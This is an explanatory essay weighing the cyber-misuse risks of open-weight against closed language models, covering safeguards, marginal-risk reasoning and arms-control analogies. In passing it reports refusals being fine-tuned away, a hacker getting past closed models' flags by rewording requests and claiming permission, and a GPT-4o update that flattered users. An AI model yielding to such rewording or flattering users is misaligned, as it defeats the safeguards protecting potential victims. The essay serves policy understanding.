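# Open-weight language models and the spread of dual-use software capability, compared with closed models

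## What open weights are, and why the same coding skill serves attack and defence

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service, usually an app, website or programming interface. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight.

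Open-weight and closed models both write software well, and the skill that finds and repairs a flaw in a program also helps attackers exploit it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut some of them off, but it can't do this with copies that people run on their own computers. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much harm this difference causes, given what attackers can already do. In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers (2026) credited open AI with wide economic and scientific benefits, but said in the same statement that governments should weigh openness against "dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks".

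### What a downloader gets

A language model is a very long calculation. The computer turns a text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. For most open-weight models, the code that specifies these steps is public and fairly short. A capable model differs from a useless one in the values of its weights, and finding those values takes months of work on thousands of chips. A person who downloads the weights gets the result without repeating that work.

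The downloader can then run the model privately, without sending anything to the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change its weights and behaviour. A bank might do this with its code, or a hospital with its records. Amazon (2026) gave customers' wish to do this as a reason for publishing Ergo's weights when it announced the model on December 1. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users also benefit because nobody else can change or retire a model they already hold.

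Some open-weight models are much harder to run than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the same number as its predecessor, Kimi K3. At four bits per weight, the compact format Moonshot chose for K3, the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. A high-end consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than forty of them. Each step of the calculation uses only about 104 billion of the weights, which saves a lot of arithmetic but much less memory, because the next step may need different ones.

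According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips and needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200 chips. Few individuals own such a machine, though cloud companies rent them out by the hour. Other models are small enough to run on a laptop. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) examined the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, and found that some were about 400 times the size of others. It concluded that a single label hides large differences in risk.

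### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. Open-source software comes with its source code, which programmers can read to see what each part of the program does. Its licence lets anyone use, study, change and pass on the program. Nobody can read trillions of weights in that way, and developers usually keep private the training data and training code that an outsider would need to rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects that this makes a model hard to replicate or audit. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* judged adoption of the Initiative's own definition of open-source AI "minimal" two years after it was proposed.

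The G7 ministers tried to settle the vocabulary with four labels, running from most to least open:

- Open Source AI with Open Data: the developer releases the weights, the code for running the model, the training code and all the training data.
- Open Source AI: the same, except that the developer may describe data that it cannot share for legal or technical reasons.
- Open Weights AI: the weights and the code for running the model, under a licence without restrictions on use.
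- Weights Available AI: the same files, under a licence that does restrict use, for instance by business size, country or purpose.

NVIDIA, which hosts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, lists the size and origin of the model's training data as undisclosed, which rules out both open-source labels. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone run, fine-tune, modify, redistribute and sell the model free of charge, but a company that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement. Because of this commercial restriction, Kimi K3 is Weights Available AI in the G7's terms, although most people call it open-weight.

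Whether a model can be downloaded matters more for misuse than how it is labelled. Moonshot's conditions apply to large businesses, and a person who runs the model privately has almost no obligations under them except to obey the law. Licences that forbid particular uses are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited it. In the debate over attack software, "open-weight" therefore usually covers both of the G7's lower tiers.

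### Who controls a model after release

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who has a copy and owns or rents the hardware | Customers whom the developer accepts |
| Who sees the use | Whoever runs the machine | The developer |
| Who can change the model | Anyone who has a copy | The developer, and customers as far as the service allows |
| Who can withdraw it | Nobody, once copies are in circulation | The developer, at any time |
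| Who can update its protections | The developer, but only in new releases | The developer, for every user at once |
| Who pays for computing | Whoever runs it | The developer, who charges customers |

Open and closed models differ less in daily use than in the table. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep records and close accounts much as OpenAI can. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4, so the model was in effect closed for twelve days. Now that the weights are public, a user turned away by every host can run a copy without one.

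Developers protect models with two kinds of safeguard, and publishing the weights affects each differently. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model itself, and are chiefly refusals of harmful requests. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include monitoring, automatic filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. AISI points out that system-level safeguards depend on control over access, so a developer cannot apply them to everyone once the weights are public. Published weights keep the trained refusals, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose.

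A developer also cannot correct a mistake in an open-weight model once it has been released. If testers find a dangerous weakness in a closed model, its developer can repair or withdraw the model that day, but old copies of an open-weight model stay as they were. A hospital that has built its systems around a model values this permanence, but it worries AISI, which calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

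### Dual-use software tasks

A dual-use software task is a programming task whose result can serve defence or attack. Suppose a volunteer maintains a small free program that opens image files, and a user publicly reports that a damaged picture makes it crash. The crash may be only a nuisance, or it may be a sign of a flaw that could let a specially made picture take control of the computer. Code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend is called an exploit.

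The maintainer needs to know whether anyone can exploit the flaw. If not, the repair can wait for the next scheduled version; otherwise the maintainer should drop other work, write a repair and warn users the same day. A harmless demonstration of the attack on the maintainer's own computer is the most convincing proof, and large software projects often ask for one before they treat a report as urgent.

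An intruder who reads the same report has the same question, because the answer shows whether the flaw is worth exploiting. Both the defender and the intruder must read the program, trace the picture's data through it and find the missing check. Their work differs only after they have the answer, when the defender writes a fix and the intruder looks for computers that still run the old version.

So a model that is good at this task is good at it for both the maintainer and the intruder. Their requests may be identical, and the text mostly doesn't show who they are or whose computer they mean to access. A refusal strict enough to stop the intruder would often stop the maintainer too. A company that hosts a model can use other evidence, such as an account's history or proof of the customer's employer. Losing system-level safeguards therefore matters more in software security than in fields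 where a harmful request is plain from its words.

Timing can favour either side. The maintainer can search for flaws before release, and one repair protects every user who installs it. But a published repair also shows where the flaw was, and users take days or weeks to update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases from repairs that were public but had not yet reached users.

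### Variants

A variant is a changed version of a program that does the same job. Programmers constantly produce harmless variants, for instance when they rewrite an old accounting program in a newer language or adapt an app to another make of phone. Coding models are good at this work, and it now costs far less than when people had to do it all by hand.

Defenders care how many versions of a harmful program exist because much of their routine work relies on recognising code they have seen before. Security companies keep records of harmful programs they have examined, and their products compare new files with those records. If a variant does not match, an analyst has to study it from scratch. Investigators also treat code shared by two attacks as evidence that the same group carried out both, and this evidence weakens as versions multiply.

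The number of variants is still a poor measure of damage. If a hundred variants enter through the same flaw, fixing it blocks them all, and security software that looks for behaviour such as the sudden encryption of every file on a disk may catch variants that no analyst has seen. More variants first add to defenders' workload, but whether they also add victims depends on how quickly people fix their systems and how many variants attackers could already make without an open-weight model.

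### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The argument over publishing weights began before language models could program. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The episode is weak evidence in today's dispute, because GPT-2 could barely write a working program and Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 1,900 times as many weights.

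In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied. Within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a public forum, and copies spread faster than Meta could have them taken down. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. That July, Meta published Llama 2 openly under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The open models of that period were clearly weaker than the closed ones; SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives Llama 2 roughly half the combined test score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

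In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, under a licence with almost no conditions. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives R1 a capability lag of 130 days, meaning that it came out 130 days after a closed model that performed about as well. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

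Chinese companies have led in open-weight models in 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks at the time of its tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed hacking material from the newer model's training data before release. On December 3 Raschka ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on a general index and Ergo first among American open-weight models, with the closed Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of both. Amazon's tests on tasks from its own businesses put Ergo above K3.1 Pro, so the order depends partly on who sets the test.

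### Three views on release

People who favour restricting release argue that developers should keep the weights of models with strong attack skills private. They see publishing such weights as proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, beyond the control of those who first had it. People who favour free release would judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would have happened without it, and they argue that this harm is small compared with the benefits to defenders and everyone else. Others, including Özcan and colleagues, would decide model by model and publish weights only where tests give credible evidence that developers and society can manage the risks.

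## The case that open weights spread dangerous software

People who want developers to withhold the weights of strong coding models argue that some downloaders will use them to write attack software, or to turn one harmful program into many versions, giving defenders more to recognise and repair. They say that the developer has already spent millions of dollars on training, so downloaders pay only for computing. Nobody monitors what downloaders do with the model, and they can train away its refusals. If the harm proves serious, the developer cannot take the model back.

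*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made most of this argument in general terms and concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) applied it to cyberattacks. One can accept the premises without supporting broad restrictions. De Gregorio favours controlling particular abilities rather than whole models, and AISI sees benefits in open weights even though it warns about irreversible misuse.

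### Cheap use after expensive training

Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. The training money would rent that hardware continuously for 48 to 97 years. They added that an attacker may not need to run a model for long, since a single critical flaw can be enough to disrupt important infrastructure.

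Customers of closed models also pay far less than the cost of training, so open weights make the most difference to an attacker who wants a model that nobody supervises. That attacker would otherwise have to train a model, steal one or deceive a closed provider, but with open weights needs to pay only for computing. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested were much cheaper to run than closed models of similar skill.

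How much this saves an attacker depends on what else the attack costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a steep fall in the cost of attack stages that used to need experts. Finding a previously unknown flaw, for instance, can take a specialist months. They proposed tracking a set of typical attacks and measuring how far AI lowers the cost of each stage.

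This is a better measure than the price of the software alone. If writing the program accounts for a tenth of the cost of an attack, and choosing victims, getting in and collecting money account for the rest, a model that writes the program for free saves the attacker at most a tenth of the total. De Gregorio, who reviewed only existing studies, lists the size of attackers' savings among the field's unanswered questions.

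### No supervision and no lasting refusals

De Gregorio lists the loss of monitoring and usage limits among the drawbacks of publishing weights, and adds that investigators find it harder to trace an attack to a particular model when no provider has a record of that model's use.

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

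Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. They tested the model before Moonshot published its weights.

Losing a closed provider's supervision matters only to the extent that the supervision works. In June 2026 the security journalist Tom Uren, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a hacker who used two closed models against at least 14 companies. The models flagged a total of ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each objection by rewording the request and claiming to have permission. Uren blamed this on how hard it is to tell legal security work from crime without knowing the user's intent, which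 a closed provider can at least investigate.

### Release cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

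Publishing a safer version solves only part of the problem. People usually install software updates because the updates protect them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability. Seger and colleagues point out that this gives malicious users a reason to keep the old version. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that developers can still slow a model's spread by ending downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement.

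A developer can publish a withheld model later, but it cannot withdraw the weights once they are public. If the developer is unsure how dangerous the model is, waiting keeps both choices open while testers learn more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every precaution before release more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a series of releases can raise risk a great deal in total, even if each raises it by an acceptable amount. A developer that judges only its own release may miss the cumulative increase.

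None of this shows that the harm is large. GPT-2 and Kimi K3 are equally impossible to recall, but nobody worries about GPT-2. An old model also becomes less useful to attackers as people fix the flaws it can find, though this happens slowly where organisations run software that no longer receives fixes.

Delaying a release can also cause permanent harm, for example if a hospital loses patients' records through a flaw that the withheld model would have found. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions, gives open release a separate one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can recall the copies. The model also allows for such penalties under controlled access, for instance if an intruder breaks into the provider or the service fails for everyone at once.

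### Many versions of one program

Seger and colleagues warned in 2023 that better models might let attackers produce customised harmful programs faster and with more variation, which would strain defences. They cited early evidence that AI-written programs could evade detection systems built for the less varied programs that humans write.

Tools that monitor a program's behaviour already limit how much work new versions cause, and analysts can study each version faster with the same models attackers use. Defenders' workload may therefore rise much less than the number of versions, or even fall.

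People who favour restriction doubt that defenders can adapt quickly enough. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Papadatos concludes that the industry should not publish models with dangerous abilities.

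Seger and colleagues also lean, tentatively, towards the view that publishing highly capable models helps attackers more than defenders. Several of their reasons concern flaws in AI models themselves, which developers struggle to find and can seldom repair completely. They say that programmers can usually repair ordinary software completely and send out the repair through automatic updates, so openness there has tended to favour defenders. A flaw that a language model finds in a web browser is an ordinary software flaw, so the argument about speed is the stronger one for attack software. That argument is weaker for a browser that updates overnight than for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated for years.

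### More people, more software or better software

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors and increases the speed and complexity of attacks" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). The warning combines three claims: that more people can produce attack software, that the same people can produce more of it, and that the software is more capable.

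The statement is about AI in general and doesn't mention open weights. Uren interprets it to mean that the agencies believe governments can no longer limit powerful attack skills to well-meaning people, because free models have come close enough to the best closed ones. But Uren argues for strengthening computer systems in response, and calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Withholding another capable model achieves less if similar ones have already spread.

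Rodriguez and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI in general. They use "capability uplift" for better skills that let more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift" for greater scale and speed. But "capability uplift" covers both more attackers and better attacks, and it helps to separate these because openness affects them differently.

The main effect of openness is to give access to people whom closed providers would turn away. In Commey's mathematical model, a group's gain in ability t years after release is q × e^(−λt), where q is the language model's usefulness to the group and λ is the yearly rate at which the group would otherwise have found a substitute. With the rates that Commey chose for illustration, sophisticated attackers would wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. One year after release, the attackers'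 gain is 39 per cent of the language model's usefulness to them, and the defenders' gain is 50 per cent. For opportunists with almost no other source, the gain is close to the language model's full usefulness.

These opportunists are also the people least able to run a large model. De Gregorio expects open weights to help people with only basic technical knowledge, while the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes the risk from the largest models mainly to well-resourced groups, which can afford the hardware and have the expertise. Both can be right if small models help amateurs with simple attacks and the largest help organised groups with harder ones. But amateurs could use a large model too if a hosting company sold cheap access with few checks on its customers.

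AI helps people who already write dangerous software produce more of it, but this effect comes mostly from AI in general, not from open weights. A criminal programmer who already has a working account with a closed provider saves time whether or not any weights are public. Open weights add to the effect when the provider's prices, usage limits or bans would have held the programmer back. They also give gangs a tool that no company can switch off in the middle of an operation. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early 2025 Gemini model, it solved 11 of 50 security challenges, and they concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale. Models have improved so much since then that the result no longer describes what AI can do.

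The best models, which are closed, set the upper limit on how capable the software can be. The British and American testers found Kimi K3 well below the leading closed models at developing exploits. Open release determines how soon others can use a given level of skill without supervision. It can also raise that level in some areas, because users can fine-tune a model on specialised material. Seger and colleagues consider such fine-tuning harder than removing safeguards, since it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise.

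Open-weight models are also moving from helping experts towards replacing them. Uren wrote in June 2026 that these models sped up experts but could not run whole attacks on request. The following month, the government testers reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network was small, nobody was defending it, and the testers gave the model initial access.

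### The comparison with arms control

The word "proliferation" in this debate comes from nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls are possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and possible to track. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear controls. Many stress that inspectors can monitor physical material far more easily than software.

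Weights are harder to control than uranium because anyone who has them can make a copy that works just as well, at almost no cost. Commey contrasts them with cheap military drones, which also give weaker forces an ability that was once expensive, but which someone has to build, transport, maintain and fly. No inspector could establish how many copies of a model exist. Casper and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to track where open-weight models go and how people use them.

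Computer chips resemble uranium more closely than model weights do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because states can control hardware directly. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) write that chips and uranium both require large investments, have both safe and harmful uses, and come in measurable grades. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues also accept that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

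Publishing weights undermines these controls because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than the thousands needed to train it. A state that cannot buy enough chips to train a model like Kimi K3 may easily obtain enough to run it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible rules, a violator using AI to automate forbidden research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Someone who wants to run a large model privately for attacks needs the same two things, and once the weights are public, controls on chips are the only remaining barrier.

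The hardware needed to run the largest models is still a substantial barrier. Few individuals own even the smallest server that can run Kimi K3, and Northflank, a company that helps customers run such models, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for heavy use. Hosting companies can supervise their customers, and a cloud company that rents out bare machines at least knows who pays. Governments can require both to check customers and keep records, which gives them some control over who runs large models even after the weights have been copied.

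Hosting companies largely can't monitor the use of smaller models, because people can run them on their own machines. Uren judged that the hacker who attacked 14 companies could have automated the work to the same degree with one such model, Qwen 3.6. As small models improve, hosting companies will see less of the dangerous use.

Arms control offers one precedent that doesn't depend on controlling a scarce material. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list of dual-use goods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls this the closest precedent for international export controls on a category of software. But export controls depend on sellers knowing their customers, and a developer that posts weights on a public website doesn't know who will download them.

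"Proliferation" accurately describes publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The word is misleading if readers take it to mean that the capability spreads only through release or has no defensive use. Commey calls the spread of a capability through unequal channels "asymmetric proliferation". When developers restrict access to weights, a well-funded attacker may steal them or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may be unable to do either.

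### What evidence the premises need

Most of the premises are factual, and several are beyond serious dispute. What remains unknown is how much each one adds to harm.

| Premise | How well established | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model costs far less than training it | Certain | How much an open-weight model lowers the cost of a whole attack |
| Nobody supervises private use | Certain | How many attackers closed providers stop, and how many of those then switch to open-weight models |
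| Users can remove refusals | Shown repeatedly | How many would-be attackers the original refusals deter |
| Nobody can recall the copies | Certain | How long an old model remains useful against repaired systems |
| More versions overburden defenders | Plausible | How many versions come from open-weight models, how much work they cause, and whether victims increase |

Evidence of misuse is hard to collect because people can run open-weight models privately. An investigator who recovers an attack program can seldom tell which model helped write it, so open-weight models may contribute to many attacks without appearing in the records. Özcan and colleagues therefore warn against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as proof of safety. But missing records do not show that misuse took place. Better evidence could come from seized computers, from controlled trials that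 compare people using open-weight models, closed models and ordinary tools, and from security companies' counts of new attack programs before and after a major model release.

One premise is a value judgement, so such data could inform it but not settle it. People who favour restriction give extra weight to irreversible harm and would accept slower progress in defence to avoid it.

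## The case that open weights add little harm

People who favour open release can accept most of these premises and still dispute how much harm follows. An attacker who downloads a model might have done the same damage with another model or with ordinary tools, in which case the release added no harm.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

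marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the expected damage if the developer publishes them minus the expected damage if it keeps the model private. Expected damage is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose attackers would be expected to cause $100 million of damage in a year if the model stayed private and $104 million if its weights were published. The marginal risk is $4 million. Investigators might trace $30 million of damage to attacks that involved the model, but attackers would have caused $26 million of that by other means. If defenders also use the model and prevent $6 million of damage, the marginal risk becomes minus $2 million, and publishing makes people safer.

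Researchers like this measure partly because it is practical. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that nobody can say with confidence how likely a rare catastrophe is, but testers can often tell whether a new model helps an attacker more than existing tools do.

### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into six steps. The 25 authors came mainly from universities, but some worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models. They tried the steps on one cyber threat, the use of models to find software flaws automatically:

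1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers need only one flaw, and skilled ones had long used automatic tools to look for it.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections, search their own software and pay people who report flaws.
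4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The team knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with one, and doubted that closed providers could reliably tell malicious searches from legitimate ones.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Language models were already helping them to test more code and to explain suspicious files.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The main one was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

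They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Using the same steps, they reached a very different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already caused clear harm and good defences were hard to find. The framework therefore does not automatically favour release.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the creation of harmful programs "requires separate analysis", so their cyber finding does not cover attackers who use models to produce many versions of one program. The finding also dates from early 2024, when open-weight models were far weaker than GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3.

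Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They judged these studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong. Seger and colleagues' 2023 analysis of cyberattacks, for example, lacked evidence that open models would add to the existing risk. A member of Kapoor's team later explained in a reply on the newsletter AI Snake Oil that "marginal" meant "compared to" the alternatives, not small.

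The framework alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### The American finding of 2024

Five months later the United States government applied the same test. President Biden had asked for advice on open weights in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not show either that the government should restrict open weights or that restrictions would never be appropriate. The agency recommended that officials gather evidence, track how far open models trailed closed ones, and preserve the option of restricting some kinds of weights later.

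In its *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and said it probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. NTIA expected the largest near-term gains to be in deceptive emails and similar tricks, and suggested that some hackers would not bother to rebuild methods that already worked.

NTIA admitted that its advice has a weakness, because evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model. By then a government could restrict only later open-weight models.

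### What attackers already have

By the early 1990s, long before language models existed, virus writers were sharing tools that automatically gave each copy of a virus a different appearance. NTIA made the broader point that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so AI might continue a trend more than start one. If an attacker can already produce thousands of superficially different copies with almost no effort, an easier way to produce them adds little.

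The argument that open weights add little harm is stronger for the number of variants of a harmful program than for their quality. Older tools mostly disguised a program, while a language model can rewrite it entirely. Rodriguez and colleagues cite AI's progress in automatically varying programs as one reason for tracking harmful ones closely.

Attackers misuse closed models too. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and their data include cases of known hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Google's closed Gemini models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies wanted to copy a model rather than carry out cyberattacks, but the case shows that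 large numbers of fraudulent accounts can get past a closed provider.

Nobody knows how often a closed provider would have given attackers the same help as an open model, because its records include the misuse it noticed but not the attackers who gave up or never tried.

Finally, other open-weight models already exist, and nobody can withdraw them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls the added risk minimal when a new model offers only abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. That seems right for a model that is slightly worse than several others, but it doesn't apply to the first open-weight model to reach a new level of skill.

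A model may add some risk even if it is only as capable as its rivals. Williams and colleagues examine the related claim that a company can safely weaken its protections once a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. They argue that misuse would stay the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because attackers can do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. The same conditions apply to a developer that publishes weights on the grounds that similar weights are already public.

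How much harm open weights add also depends on the attacker, as in Commey's model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that a state such as China may have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may rely more on open ones.

### Code as a share of an attack's cost

A model that makes an attack's code cheaper to produce does not change the attack's other costs. If code makes up a share s of the total cost and the model divides the cost of code by k, the total falls by a fraction s × (1 − 1/k), which is always less than s.

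The following figures are invented. An operation costs $10,000, and a model makes the code 45 times cheaper.

| | Code is a tenth of the cost | Code is six tenths of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code, before and after | $1,000, then $22 | $6,000, then $133 |
| Everything else | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| New total | $9,022 | $4,133 |
| Saving | about 10% | about 59% |
| Operations for $100,000 | 11 instead of 10 | 24 instead of 10 |

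A large fall in the price of code barely changes what the attacker can afford in the first case, but more than doubles the number of attacks in the second. However, the table assumes that without the model the attacker would have no such tool. If the attacker already had another model that made code 40 times cheaper, the new one would save only another $17, even in the second case.

Nobody has established the true share. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to identify the most costly stages of typical attacks by combining records of real break-ins with experts' estimates, and they call such costs "subjective and context-dependent". An email fraud may need hardly any code, while an attack through a previously unknown flaw may need a lot. Time, expertise and the ability to repeat a step against many victims count as costs, and people disagree about how to value them.

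Code's share of an attack's cost may also be the wrong measure of how much a model helps the attacker. The misuse that Rodriguez and colleagues collected includes researching victims and writing persuasive messages. Suppose code is a tenth of the cost, and research and messages are another half. A model that removed the cost of code would cut the total by 10%, but if it also made research and messages five times cheaper, the total would fall by about 50%. For somebody who can't program, code is a barrier, and removing it may make possible an attack that no saving on the other stages would have.

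Studies of criminal forums give the cost argument some support. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divided fraudsters' activity on Dread, an underground forum, into six stages. The final two, Execution and Extraction, contained only 8 of more than 1,000 mentions of AI. It concluded that its findings only partly support the common belief that AI lowers barriers throughout cybercrime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found much scepticism about AI among cybercriminals, who were mostly trying to use mainstream products and had little success with AI tools made for crime.

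However, forum posts show what people talk about, not what they spend. *All the Pieces Matter!* found signs that fraudsters treat AI as routine in the stage where they mention it most, and people may stop discussing a tool once it is ordinary. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* came out in March 2026, four months before Kimi K3, so it can't cover how criminals responded to the strongest open-weight models.

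### The moving baseline

The arguments so far all depend on the baseline, meaning the tools and models counted as already available. Developers can set the baseline at whatever exists on the day of release, but each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raised risk by 3%, a developer willing to accept any increase below 5% would approve all of them, although together they would raise risk by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34).

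*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the gradual rise in total risk "risk creep". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that when a company judges its own release against a shifting baseline, outsiders must take its word for the result.

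Marginal reasoning can also let everybody avoid responsibility. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* gave the example of a race to build superintelligent AI. On the commenter's assumptions, adding a third developer raises the chance of disaster only from 86.4% to 89.28%. The increase looks small because the first two developers have already made disaster very likely.

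Defenders of the marginal test reply that it is still the right test for a single decision. If nine releases have already happened, withholding the tenth prevents only the 3% that the tenth would add. The 34% is a good reason for governments to watch the total, but a developer can do little to reduce it by keeping one model private.

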